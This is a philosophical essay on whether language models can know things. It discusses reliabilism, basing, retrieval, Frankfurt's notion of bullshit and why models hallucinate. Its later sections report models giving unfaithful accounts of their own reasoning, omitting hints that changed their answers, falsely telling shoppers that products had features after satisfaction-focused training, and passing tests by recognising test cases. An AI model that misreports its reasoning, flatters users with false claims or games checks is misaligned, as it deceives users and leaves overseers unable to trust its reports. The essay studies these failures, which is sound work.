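Alvin Goldman, the leading reliabilist, shares the feeling that Truetemp does not know, but explains it away. He thinks we judge beliefs by comparing how they were formed with familiar good and bad ways of forming beliefs, such as eyesight and wishful thinking, and Truetemp's implant resembles none of the good ones. Nagel finds this incomplete, because a case that resembles neither kind should leave us with no opinion rather than a negative one.

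Nagel replies that Truetemp is not really a reliable believer. The device only makes him think of a temperature, and he then has to accept the thought. Accepting any strange thought that comes to mind is a bad method, even if the thoughts happen to come from a good thermometer. We could instead imagine that he forms the belief automatically, as people do when they see a table, but Nagel argues that our intuitions about that version are not worth much, because the story has already made us think of him as puzzling over his own thoughts. Beebe (2004), in *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties*, similarly argues that Lehrer leaves out so much that readers fill in the story with mistaken assumptions.

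If Nagel is right, it matters whether a model has any check on the answers its weights produce. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to decline questions about unfamiliar names, which was a crude check that Truetemp lacks, though it sometimes failed. A model can also describe how developers trained it and how often such systems make mistakes, whereas Truetemp knows nothing about his implant. But the model may not have used that information when it answered.

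### Forgotten evidence

People also forget how they learned much of what they know, so they would know very little if forgetting the source destroyed knowledge. Most people, for example, believe that tigers are native to Asia but cannot remember how they learned it. In 1986 Gilbert Harman argued that such cases are a problem for any theory that requires a justified belief to fit the evidence a person has now. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* gives the example of someone who knows Fred's name but has forgotten whether Fred or a friend told him.

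Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, who defend the theory that Harman attacked, reply that people in these cases still have evidence, though not the evidence they started with. These people have reason to think that their memory is fairly accurate, and the experience of recollecting something makes it seem true to them. A model could have something like the first kind of evidence if, for example, its training text included the results of tests on similar models. It could have the second kind only if something in it functions like conscious recollection.

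Evidence about a memory's accuracy has to come from outside that memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes a driver, Roxanne, who "confirms" that her fuel gauge is accurate by reading it repeatedly and noting each time that the tank contains what the gauge shows. A model that checked its answer about Koraku-en by recalling the answer again would do much the same.

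The comparison with human memory has another weakness. Someone who has forgotten who told her about tigers did once hear or read about them, and could judge whether the source was good. Cappelen and Dever point out that a model does not understand English when training begins, so it cannot learn anything by reading the text. This matters less later in pretraining, when the model can handle English well, but training still doesn't require it to assess a guidebook before the guidebook changes its weights.

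Someone can also believe a rumour for no good reason and later forget that it was a rumour. Some theories imply that forgetting makes the belief justified, which many philosophers find unacceptable. Similarly, a model may recall a claim it learned from a joke on a forum in the same way as one it learned from an encyclopedia. The comparison with memory therefore shows that it is possible to know something without still having the original evidence, but not that every recalled answer began with good evidence.

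### Whether an inclination can be evidence

Cappelen and Dever think that models have evidence for their beliefs. They propose, as a "toy model", that ChatGPT believes something because it is inclined to say it, and that this inclination is also its evidence. They reject the simple explanation that models know what they know because their training text states it, since models reject some of what is in that text and know things that are not in it.

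Cappelen and Dever ask why a model's trained inclination to finish a sentence in a certain way could not be evidence, for the model, that the finished sentence is true. A person's urge to finish a sentence in a certain way is not usually evidence of this kind, but they compare the model's inclination with our sense of grammar. An English speaker can tell immediately that "the tea drank has she" is wrong, usually without being able to state the rule. That sense comes from long exposure to the language and a brain suited to learning it, and we treat it as evidence. They also suggest that a model may "look" to see what the capital of Mongolia is, using a kind of perception that people do not have. They admit that the differences between a model's training and a person's might matter, and that the model's inclinations may be evidence only in an extended sense.

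The comparison works better for grammar than for geography. Good English depends largely on how English speakers talk, so a speaker's trained sense of it is a good guide. The location of Mongolia's capital does not depend on what anyone is inclined to write, so a model's inclination to name a location is evidence only if the model learned from accurate text and its training preserved that information.

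The proposal also seems to make evidence too easy to have. A model that invents a court case was inclined to produce the invented name, so it would have evidence that the case exists. Cappelen and Dever could reply that evidence can mislead, as an optical illusion does. A better version of their view would take into account how strong the inclination is. In the well-calibrated base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, stronger inclinations would then be better evidence. This would fit the views, surveyed in *Reliabilism and Its Rivals* (2026), that combine reliabilism with a requirement for evidence. But an internalist will still ask whether the model can tell how strong its inclination is.

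Cappelen and Dever also point out that ChatGPT can give reasons when asked. For example, it supported its claim that the Velvet Underground influenced punk by describing the band's abrasive sound and do-it-yourself attitude. They regard this as a substantial justification. But these reasons would support the claim even if they played no part in why the model made it.

### Holding a belief for a reason

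The basing relation is the connection between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. A juror might have seen fingerprint evidence that proves a defendant guilty but believe he is guilty because she dislikes his face. She has a good reason for her belief and could state it if asked, but her belief is not based on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, philosophers generally agree that a belief is justified only if it is based on a reason, though they disagree about what basing is.

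On the most common account, the reason has to cause the belief. But it has to do so in the right way. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he spills hot tea on his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he saw Sylvia helped to cause his belief about his leg, but it is not his reason for it. In 2012 Kevin McCain tried to exclude such cases by describing what would happen if someone intervened. Roughly, a belief is based on certain reasons if:

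1. each of the reasons is a direct cause of the belief;
2. the person would still have the belief if we removed every other direct cause and left these reasons in place.

Seeing Sylvia fails the first condition because it caused the belief only through the spilled tea and the pain.

Lehrer objected to causal accounts of knowledge with the story of a superstitious lawyer. A tarot reading convinces the lawyer that his client is innocent of a murder. He then finds a complicated argument that proves it, but the crime is so horrible that the argument would not have convinced him without the reading. Lehrer thought that the argument gives the lawyer knowledge even though it did not cause his belief. Goldman disagreed, saying that the lawyer does not know his client is innocent if the tarot reading alone determined his belief.

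*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) lists accounts of basing that do not require a cause, including one that depends on whether the reason seems good to the believer and another that depends on what the believer would say to defend the belief. Language models would easily meet the second condition, because they can produce a defence of almost anything. The juror would also meet it. The causal account is more useful here, partly because researchers can intervene on a model far more easily than on a person.

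### What a model writes and what it does

A model's written reasoning can cause its answer only if it comes before the answer, because the model predicts each word from the words before it. Models often do much better on mathematics when they reason at length first, so the written steps, or at least the extra computation, contribute to their answers.

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That method gives the correct answer, but it was not the one the model had used.

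Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the reasoning that models write before they answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the change, and the model's reasoning should have mentioned it. Of two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. This shows that written reasoning can leave out something that changed the answer, although the rest of the reasoning may still be relevant.

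People also misreport their reasons. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people asked why they preferred one item to another gave plausible reasons that had not guided their choice. People can still believe things for reasons, but a fluent explanation, whether from a person or a model, does not prove what the reason was.

### Good explanations and successful actions

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that a model's explanations can fail in two opposite ways while sounding equally coherent. In the first of two engineering tasks, a model tried to speed up programs by choosing among 12 instructions for the compiler, the software that turns code into a form the processor can run. The model could see only indirect signs of what the processor was doing. In the second, it adjusted 24 settings for training a neural network and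 could see directly whether the training was going well. In each round, the model stated a hypothesis and made a change. Chacón Sartori counted an action as successful if it improved the result, and an explanation as "grounded" if the measurements changed as predicted.

On the compiler task, 72% of the actions succeeded but only 41% of the explanations were grounded. On the neural network task, 90% of the explanations were grounded but only 60% of the actions succeeded. In one compiler test, the model tried to reduce how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the failure rate stayed at about 22%, so the speedup must have come from something else. In a neural network test, the model correctly identified that training had become unstable and it limited the size of each weight adjustment, but the network's error then rose from 0.77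 to 1.17.

These results are good evidence that a model can act well with a wrong explanation, and can explain a problem correctly without being able to fix it. Chacón Sartori also concludes that the models' actions are not based on their explanations, but the results do not show this. A doctor who correctly diagnoses an infection and prescribes an antibiotic that fails has still prescribed it because of the diagnosis. Similarly, limiting the adjustments is a sensible response to unstable training, so the model may well have done it because of its diagnosis. The compiler results do not support his conclusion either, since people often act on false beliefs and succeed by luck. To find out whether the explanation guided the action, an experimenter would have to change the explanation and see whether the action changed too.

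The size of the contrast is also uncertain, since the gap between the two measures differed by 61 percentage points between the tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 33 to 91. The tasks also differed in more than how much the model could see. Chacón Sartori assumed coherence rather than measuring it, because the required format made the model link its observations, hypothesis and action. Chacón Sartori says that two tasks can show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are.

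### Answering from a document

An answer based on retrieved passages seems to avoid many of these problems, because the model has a document that supports its claim. A search program finds passages that share important words with the query, or whose vectors are close to the query's vector, and the software adds the best matches to the model's input with the question. The model then uses both to answer, often adding a citation.

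When a model consults a source, its weights still hold whatever it learned in training. If a model opens a guidebook that puts Koraku-en in Okayama, it may take the city from the guidebook, recall it from training, or do both. The citation would look the same in each case. By McCain's test, the answer is based on the guidebook only if the guidebook directly affected it and would have been enough without the model's memory.

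A citation can also be wrong because the page does not support the claim. In 2025 Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford University checked the sources that models gave for their answers to medical questions. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, its sources did not support about 30% of its individual statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Newer models may do better, but a claim with a link is a retrieved answer in the sense used here only if the linked document states the claim.

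Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested how models respond when the supplied text changes. They started from the Bayesian idea that a belief comes in degrees, which evidence should raise or lower. If H is a claim, E a piece of evidence and θ everything the believer already has to go on, then

E confirms H if P(H | E, θ) > P(H | θ)

Evidence against H should make it less probable, and irrelevant evidence should make no difference. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of text and asked for an answer and a confidence level. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions:

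| Text supplied with the question | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73% |
| A correct explanation | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| About half of the correct explanation | 94.8% | 82% |
| A correct explanation plus sentences contradicting it | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| An explanation altered to conflict with the correct one | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| An explanation for a different question | 86.1% | 70% |
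| The right answer, reached by guesswork or vague memory | 90.2% | 88% |

Correct explanations raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 18.5 points, so it clearly used the text. But it did not simply repeat what it read, since altered explanations lowered its accuracy by only 5.5 points. Some of these may have made the right answer harder to find without ruling it out, but the model probably disregarded many of them because they conflicted with what it had learned in training. Answering from memory is reasonable when the text is wrong, as when a well-informed reader ignores a misprint, but it is a fault when the memory is out of date and the document is right.

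The model handled irrelevant text less well. Its confidence fell by about six points, although under Bayesian rules it should have stayed the same. When Kim and colleagues used text from a completely different field, such as the solution to an arithmetic problem, the results moved closer to those with no text. This suggests that the model had trouble recognizing that a passage on a related subject was irrelevant to the question.

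Kim and colleagues conclude that language models do not have justified belief in the Bayesian sense, but their experiment is not a clean test of that. The confidence figures apply to whichever answer the model gave. If an altered explanation led the model to change its answer, its confidence in the new answer does not show how much confidence it had lost in the old one. They also did not test people, who do not follow Bayesian rules perfectly either, and both models they tested are now old.

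In another test, every supplied passage contained the right answer, but some cited a reputable authority and others an anonymous online post. Both models' stated confidence was higher when the passage cited the reputable authority. This is a reasonable response to the evidence, although the more credible passages did not lead to more correct answers.

### Training a model not to recall

One way to make a model rely on its documents is to teach it as few facts as possible during training. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other things in the training text with labels such as PERSON184. Each name kept the same label throughout a document but could get a different one in the next, so a model could learn how sentences about people and cities work without learning facts about any particular person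 or city. They also masked the names in questions and in the passages supplied with them, then used software to put the real names back into the answers. For comparison, they trained ordinary models of the same design on the unmasked text.

In one pair of 1.7-billion-weight models, the ordinary model answered 24.7% of questions correctly from memory, and the masked model answered 1.1%. When the researchers supplied the relevant passage for questions from the same benchmark, the masked model scored 53.8% and the ordinary one 47.7%. In terms of McCain's test, masking removes most of the other possible causes of an answer, so a correct answer is much more likely to be based on the passage.

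The researchers then let both models decide whether to search Wikipedia. On questions people had typed into Google, the masked model gave unsupported answers 13.2% of the time, compared with 21.5% for the ordinary model. It was also right more often (44.9% against 38.2%). The masked model searched for 56% of the questions and the ordinary model for 41%. Even 56% is surprisingly low for a model that can recall almost nothing, so removing a model's memory does not by itself teach it when to search. In a separate test where the software always supplied passages, the masked model declined to answer 19% of these questions and the ordinary model 11%.

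The researchers masked the questions too, which makes the fall in recall less remarkable. Nobody could say from memory which city PLACE1 is in, even if they knew a lot about Japanese gardens. The largest models had only three billion weights, and the researchers also trained each one further on the kind of task they were testing, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models in common use. A masked model also loses the ability to catch a document's mistakes. If a guidebook places Koraku-en in Kyoto, an ordinary model may recall that the garden is in Okayama, but a masked model has almost nothing in its weights to check the guidebook against.

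## Whether models aim at truth

The sceptic's fifth premise is that a knower aims at the truth. A salesman who tells every customer that a used car had one careful owner, whether or not it did, will sometimes be right, but nobody would think he knew. Some philosophers say language models are in the same position even when their answers are true. They call what models write "bullshit", a technical term in philosophy since Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit*.

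### Frankfurt's bullshitter

One of Frankfurt's examples of bullshit is a Fourth of July orator who praises America's divinely guided founders. The orator is not lying, because he is not trying to make anyone believe something he thinks is false. He wants the audience to see him as a patriot and doesn't care whether his remarks about the founders are true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, but a bullshitter pays no attention to it. *Epistemically exploitative bullshit* explains that a liar mainly deceives people about the facts and only indirectly about his lying, while a bullshitter mainly deceives them about what he is doing, because he pretends to be reporting how things are.

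The garden Koraku-en, which is in Okayama, can illustrate how bullshit differs from other failures:

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Someone says what they believe is false so that others will believe it. | A guide who knows where the garden is says "Kyoto" to sell a tour there. |
| Honest error | Someone sincerely says something false. | A guide misreads a map and says "Kyoto". |
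| Hallucination | Someone seems to perceive what is not there. | A feverish traveller sees the garden from a hotel window in Tokyo. |
| Confabulation | Someone fills a gap in memory with invented details, without meaning to deceive. | A patient with amnesia describes a visit to the garden that never happened. |
| Bullshit | Someone makes a claim without caring whether it is true. | A guide who has no idea says "Okayama" to sound well informed. |

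Only the last guide gives the right city, so bullshit can be true.

In computing, "hallucination" has a different meaning. Wyatt, in *Output first*, quotes OpenAI's definition of hallucinations as "instances where a model confidently generates an answer that isn't true". An invented court case that happens to match a real one is not a hallucination by that definition, but it is by Floridi and colleagues' definition, because no evidence supported it. The more ordinary fabrication, an answer that cites a nonexistent case, is a hallucination by both definitions.

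The psychological meaning of "hallucination" fits models badly. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* uses the example of Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating in front of him. A text-only model cannot misperceive in this way because it sees nothing. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) go further in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, arguing that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, even metaphorically, because the human mind is the wrong comparison.

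### The case against ChatGPT

In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow argued that everything ChatGPT writes is bullshit, including the parts that are true. They call bullshit "hard" if the speaker intends to mislead people about their aims, and "soft" if not. They take the soft kind from one of Frankfurt's examples. Fania Pascal, a friend of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, was ill and told him that she felt like a dog that had been run over. She neither knew nor cared how such a dog feels, but she was hardly trying to deceive him about that.

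Their argument that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit has five steps:

1. A claim is bullshit if its speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
3. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to them.
4. If it has some, they come from its design, which is to produce text that resembles human writing. That makes it aim to be convincing, not accurate, so it is again indifferent.
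5. Either way, what ChatGPT writes is bullshit.

This argument does not depend on whether ChatGPT is an agent. It is also compatible with ChatGPT's answers often being true, since good bullshit usually contains some truth.

The argument for hard bullshit requires something like agency, because hard bullshit involves an intention to mislead. Hicks and his co-authors suggest that training resembles artificial selection, and that the function it gives a model can be close enough to an intention. They say ChatGPT's function is to pass for a normal conversation partner, so it misleads people about what it is. They admit that this depends on controversial views about the mind. They also suggest that the intention may belong to someone else, such as a student who hands in a chatbot's essay without caring whether it is accurate. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) calls this "Frankfurtian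 bullshit by proxy".

### Indifference without attitudes

The third step infers indifference to truth from a lack of attitudes. A rock has no concern for truth either, but that doesn't make it a bullshitter. Hicks and his co-authors anticipate this objection and reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like assertions. But a railway departure board also has no attitudes and displays what look like assertions, and these are not bullshit, because the board gets its times from a system that tracks the trains. Whether text is bullshit therefore seems to depend on how the truth affects it, which the third step does not mention.

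Sarah Fisher's reply, also from 2024, starts from a related worry. If a model has no intentions, it is not a speaker and does not say anything, just as pebbles on a beach that happen to spell "hi" do not greet anyone. Fisher therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" without referring to attitudes. A system does it when it answers a factual question with a claim it has not assessed for truth. Fisher thinks models do this when they generate text freely, but not when they check a draft against outside sources or pass on what they have looked up. In October 2023, ChatGPT gave her a detailed account of the British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. A month later, it answered the same question by saying there was no record of such an event.

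On this definition, neither the retrieved answer nor the proved answer is bullshit, even if the retrieved answer relies on a poor document. The recalled answer is harder to classify. A person asked for the capital of France normally says "Paris" from memory without checking, and nobody would call that bullshitting. Fisher could reply that the person assessed the claim when she first learned it. Pretraining includes no such step, though some models roughly check whether a name is familiar before they answer.

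In *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, Tigard (2025) accepts that what models write can resemble bullshit but denies that they are bullshitters, because they lack the aims of Frankfurt's bullshitter. This is a fair reading of Frankfurt, but it does not support the claim that models know things, because if a model has no aims at all, it does not aim at the truth either.

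David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan proposed in 2025 to judge the text instead of the process that produced it. Wyatt sets out their three reasons. First, developers fine-tune some models for correctness, and those models seem to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. Second, a human bullshitter could have cared about the truth, but it is doubtful that a model could. Third, a definition should be selective. "Bullshit" is a natural response when a chatbot lists five articles that do not exist but not when it finds real flaws in a draft paper, and Hicks and his co-authors have to use the word for both.

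Gunkel and Coghlan do not define bullshit in detail, so Wyatt supplies a definition: an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it does not further any of the inquiry's aims. The disadvantage is that honest mistakes then count as bullshit, since a passer-by who sincerely gives a tourist the wrong directions does not further her inquiry either. People also struggle to agree on which texts are bullshit. In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), people looked for four forms of it in chatbots' replies, including empty rhetoric and vague qualifiers, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance. And a definition based on the text alone does not help to assess the sceptic's premise, because a lucky invention and a well-founded answer can consist of the same words.

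Routledge's *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (late 2025) argued that these three replies either fail to meet the Glasgow argument on its own terms or do so only in part. For example, Fisher changes the definition of bullshit, and Gunkel and Coghlan change what it applies to. Routledge instead keeps Frankfurt's framework and argues that the critique has implausible implications within that framework. A shorter version, *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), gives two reasons. The first is that a bullshitter disregards the truth for the sake of some other motive. An actor rehearsing lines is indifferent to whether they are true but is not bullshitting, because the actor has no such motive, and neither does a chatbot. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* quotes a later statement by Frankfurt that supports this reading, in which he says that bullshitters care primarily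 about manipulating opinions and attitudes.

Second, a system can track the truth indirectly. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. The compass is a good answer to the claim that models have no connection to truth, but it does not show that models aim at truth, because a compass tracks north without aiming at anything. Routledge also relies on theories of artefact function, which are more useful here. On Larry Wright's 1973 account, roughly, a thing's function is whatever effect explains why the thing is there. We can then ask whether a model's habits of answering are there because they produce true answers, which depends on how developers trained it.

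### What training rewards

Some training makes models less attentive to the truth. Liang and colleagues tested small Llama models as shopping assistants in a simulated marketplace. A user wanted a product with a certain feature, and the assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it did not, or no information either way. The researchers compared the models before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

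| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature was present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To measure indifference, they compared the probability p that a model assigned to a statement in a multiple-choice test with y, which is 1 if the model then claimed that the statement was true and 0 if it claimed the opposite. Their "Bullshit Index" is

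BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between the two. An honest model's claims follow its probabilities, so r is close to 1 and the index is close to 0. A consistent liar's claims are the reverse of its probabilities, so r is close to −1, and the index is again close to 0. This matches Frankfurt's view that liars pay attention to the truth. If claims and probabilities are unrelated, the index is 1. The index also separates two kinds of false answer: a model that reports a mistaken probability faithfully has made an honest mistake, while a model that ignores its own probabilities has not.

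Training for customer satisfaction raised the index by about 0.29. The models' internal estimates remained much more accurate than their claims, so the training had mostly weakened the link between the two. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, trained on a reward that favours pleasing the customer, so the figures do not show how indifferent to truth today's chatbots are. The result is still a problem for developers, and it also counts against the Glasgow argument, because if every model were indifferent to truth by design, the training could not have made these models much more indifferent.

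In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that all training on human ratings has this effect, because raters prefer confident and complete answers to admissions of ignorance. In one example, a chatbot with no access to a clock said that it was 3:47 pm in Tokyo, then apologised when the user questioned this. DeVilling concludes that truth has no influence on what this training rewards. That is too strong, since raters can mark down false statements they notice. But a confident tone is easier to notice than a wrong date, and raters cannot penalise errors they miss.

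Training on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, rewards only correct answers, however convincing the wrong ones are, so the fourth step of the Glasgow argument does not apply to it. The argument for hard bullshit makes this difficulty worse, because if selection can give ChatGPT the goal of seeming human, then selection for correct answers can give a model the goal of answering correctly.

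The third step applies however a model is trained. If models have no intentions, the argument implies that even a computer-checked proof written by a model is soft bullshit. Defenders of the argument could accept this, but then calling a model's text soft bullshit would no longer be a reason to distrust it.

Strictly, this training rewards whatever passes the check. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so for proofs, passing is almost the same as being right. But a program can pass its tests without solving the problem at all, by recognising the test cases and printing the expected outputs. No program checks most answers about gardens or court cases.

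### Why a model guesses

A model may fabricate answers for reasons other than not aiming at truth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that pretraining would produce some falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text were true, and that models keep guessing afterwards because of how developers grade them.

The first part of the argument connects writing statements with classifying them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and the other half are false ones chosen at random. Any language model can take this test, because we can count a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that wrote only true statements, with sensible probabilities, would do very well. So if the true and false statements are hard to tell apart, the model must also make errors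 when it writes. Kalai and colleagues prove that

writing errors ≥ 2 × classification errors − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

where both kinds of error are rates, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the chosen threshold, which they set at 1 divided by the number of wrong answers. Pretraining tends to keep δ small.

Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person who does not appear in the training text. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as wrong. It is therefore right about the false half of the test and mistaken about the true half, and its classification error is 50%. Here δ is zero, so the formula gives a writing error of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A randomly chosen date would be wrong about as often.

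Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only by seeing it in its training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts are missing from that text by counting those that appear in it exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who reasoned that if many facts of some kind appear only once, many others probably do not appear at all. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate does not apply to facts that a model can work out from others, or to a model that looks the answer up. Facts that appear in many texts, such as those about Koraku-en, are not at risk in this way.

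A model could still avoid a false answer by saying "I don't know". The second part of the argument is that many models don't because of how they are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who want high scores on such tests have a reason to build models that guess.

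Their remedy is to tell the model in the question that it should answer only if it is more than t confident, and that a wrong answer will cost t/(1 − t) points. A right answer still earns one point, and "I don't know" earns nothing. For a model with confidence p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 80% confident can expect 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points for answering and should answer. At 70% it can expect 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points and should decline.

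The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's summary of the paper compared two of its models on a test of short factual questions. All three score rows below follow from its figures for right and wrong answers:

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Declined | 1 | 52 |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score at t = 0.5 | −51 | −4 |
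| Score at t = 0.75 | −201 | −56 |

The older model scores two points higher than the newer one if errors aren't penalized, and much lower if they are. Both models would have scored higher under either penalty if they had declined every question.

Some graders have since begun to penalize wrong answers. The overall score on AA-Omniscience, a test Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining to answer, which is equivalent to setting t at 0.5. Researchers have also trained models with rewards for accurate confidence estimates. However, practice varies among developers, as the wide range of guessing rates in autumn 2026 shows.

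Declining at the right moments is also not enough if the wording hides doubt. DeVilling imagines a model that is 70% confident about each of 50 trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if it states every answer flatly, users cannot tell that 15 are likely to be wrong.

### Success through competence

Virtue accounts build the premise about aiming at truth into the definition of knowledge. Ernest Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. A skilful shot can still hit the target by luck, as when one gust of wind blows it off course and another blows it back. Sosa calls a shot "apt" if it hits the target because of the archer's skill, and he holds that knowledge is apt belief, which is belief that is true because of the believer's competence. This explains why Gettier's Smith lacks knowledge. His belief is true because of the coins in his own pocket,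 not because he reasoned well. John Greco similarly holds that knowledge is a success for which the knower deserves credit.

Sosa does not think that all knowledge requires choosing to aim at truth, as an archer chooses a target. On his view, then, a sceptic cannot rule out all knowledge in models by saying that they have never made that choice. In *Judgment and Agency* (2015) he says that some beliefs aim at truth only in the sense that a heart aims to circulate blood. Sight has the function of getting a person's surroundings right, and it can give her a basic kind of knowledge, which he calls animal knowledge, without her deciding anything. Training that favours true answers could give a model this kind of aim, as evolution did for sight. The proved answer is the best candidate, because training against a proof checker rewards almost nothing except valid proofs. The case for the recalled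 answer is weaker, since ratings reward both accuracy and appeal.

Sosa also describes a higher kind of knowledge, which requires judgment. A quiz show contestant may give what she regards as a guess because there is a prize for being right and no penalty for being wrong. She wants to be right, but Sosa says she is not judging that her answer is true. To judge, she would have to aim to answer competently as well as correctly, and to keep quiet when she could not. Tests that don't penalize wrong answers train models to behave like the contestant. Kalai's scoring rule rewards models for behaving like someone who judges, but that may not be enough for judgment if judgment has to be intentional.

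DeVilling takes the same practical approach to the virtues of machines. A model counts as intellectually humble if the doubt it expresses matches its confidence and it does not assert what it cannot support, whatever is going on inside it. This is a reasonable standard for developers, but it does not meet Linda Zagzebski's definition of an intellectual virtue, which includes a motive to reach the truth. A disposition to produce hedged sentences is not a motive. However, her requirement is hard to reconcile with simple cases of human knowledge. When the lights go out in a power cut, everyone in the room immediately knows that it is dark, including people with no interest in finding out.

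Greco's condition raises a separate problem, because the credit for the recalled answer seems to belong mostly to the people who wrote about Koraku-en. Jennifer Lackey raised the same objection about human knowledge in 2007. A visitor arriving in Chicago asks the first passer-by for directions to the Sears Tower and gets correct ones. He seems to know the way, although the passer-by deserves most of the credit. Defenders of virtue accounts reply that the visitor deserves some credit too, since he would not have asked a small child or believed an absurd answer. Pretraining involves less of this screening, because the developers choose the text and the model's weights change to fit whatever the text contains.

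## When combining existing text produces new knowledge

Some sceptics think that other people deserve the credit for everything a language model gets right, because it can only rearrange what they have found out. These sceptics see its text as synthesis, which combines existing statements into a text or conclusion that no single one of them contains, and they think synthesis is not knowledge.

"Synthesis" describes how a text was produced, while "knowledge" depends on whether a claim is true and how well it is supported. Suppose a historian compares a ship's log with a parish register and works out that a sailor was at sea on the day of his daughter's baptism. Neither document mentions this, so her conclusion is a synthesis. She also knows it if both documents are sound, but not if the register is a forgery. Knowledge doesn't require synthesis either, since a birdwatcher who sees a heron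 on a pond knows it is there without combining any texts.

Sceptics therefore need a further reason to say that recombined text is not knowledge, and defenders of language models need one to say that it is, because a new sentence can be unsupported.

### Summary, interpolation, inference and discovery

Texts go beyond their sources by different amounts, and the support they need differs accordingly:

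| Kind of synthesis | Example | What makes it more than a plausible arrangement of words |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | A model turns a long guidebook into a paragraph. | The guidebook contains every claim in the paragraph, and the omissions do not change its meaning. |
| Interpolation | From a town's population in 2000 and 2020, a model estimates the figure for 2010. | There is reason to think that the population changed steadily. |
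| Inference | One source puts Koraku-en in Okayama and another puts Okayama on the island of Honshu, so the garden is on Honshu. | The conclusion follows from the sources, or they make it likely. |
| Discovery | In 1718 Edmond Halley compared ancient star positions with recent ones and found that some stars had moved. | Evidence or proof establishes something that nobody had established before. |

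The kinds overlap, since Halley's discovery was also an inference. Summary can mislead by omission, though it looks the safest. If a medical review finds that a drug helps adults and harms children, summarizing it as "the drug helps" misrepresents the review, even though that claim appears in it.

Interpolation is particularly risky with language models because they are so good at filling gaps with plausible values. If a town had 10,000 people in 2000 and 20,000 in 2020, "about 15,000" sounds right for 2010. But if most of the newcomers came to work at a car factory that opened in 2015, that figure is too high, and a reader couldn't tell from the estimate alone.

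The inference about Honshu is much more secure. Anyone with good reason to accept both sources has good reason to accept the conclusion, so a model's having "merely" combined them is no objection. But few useful inferences are this secure, and it can take years to find out whether a less secure one was right.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

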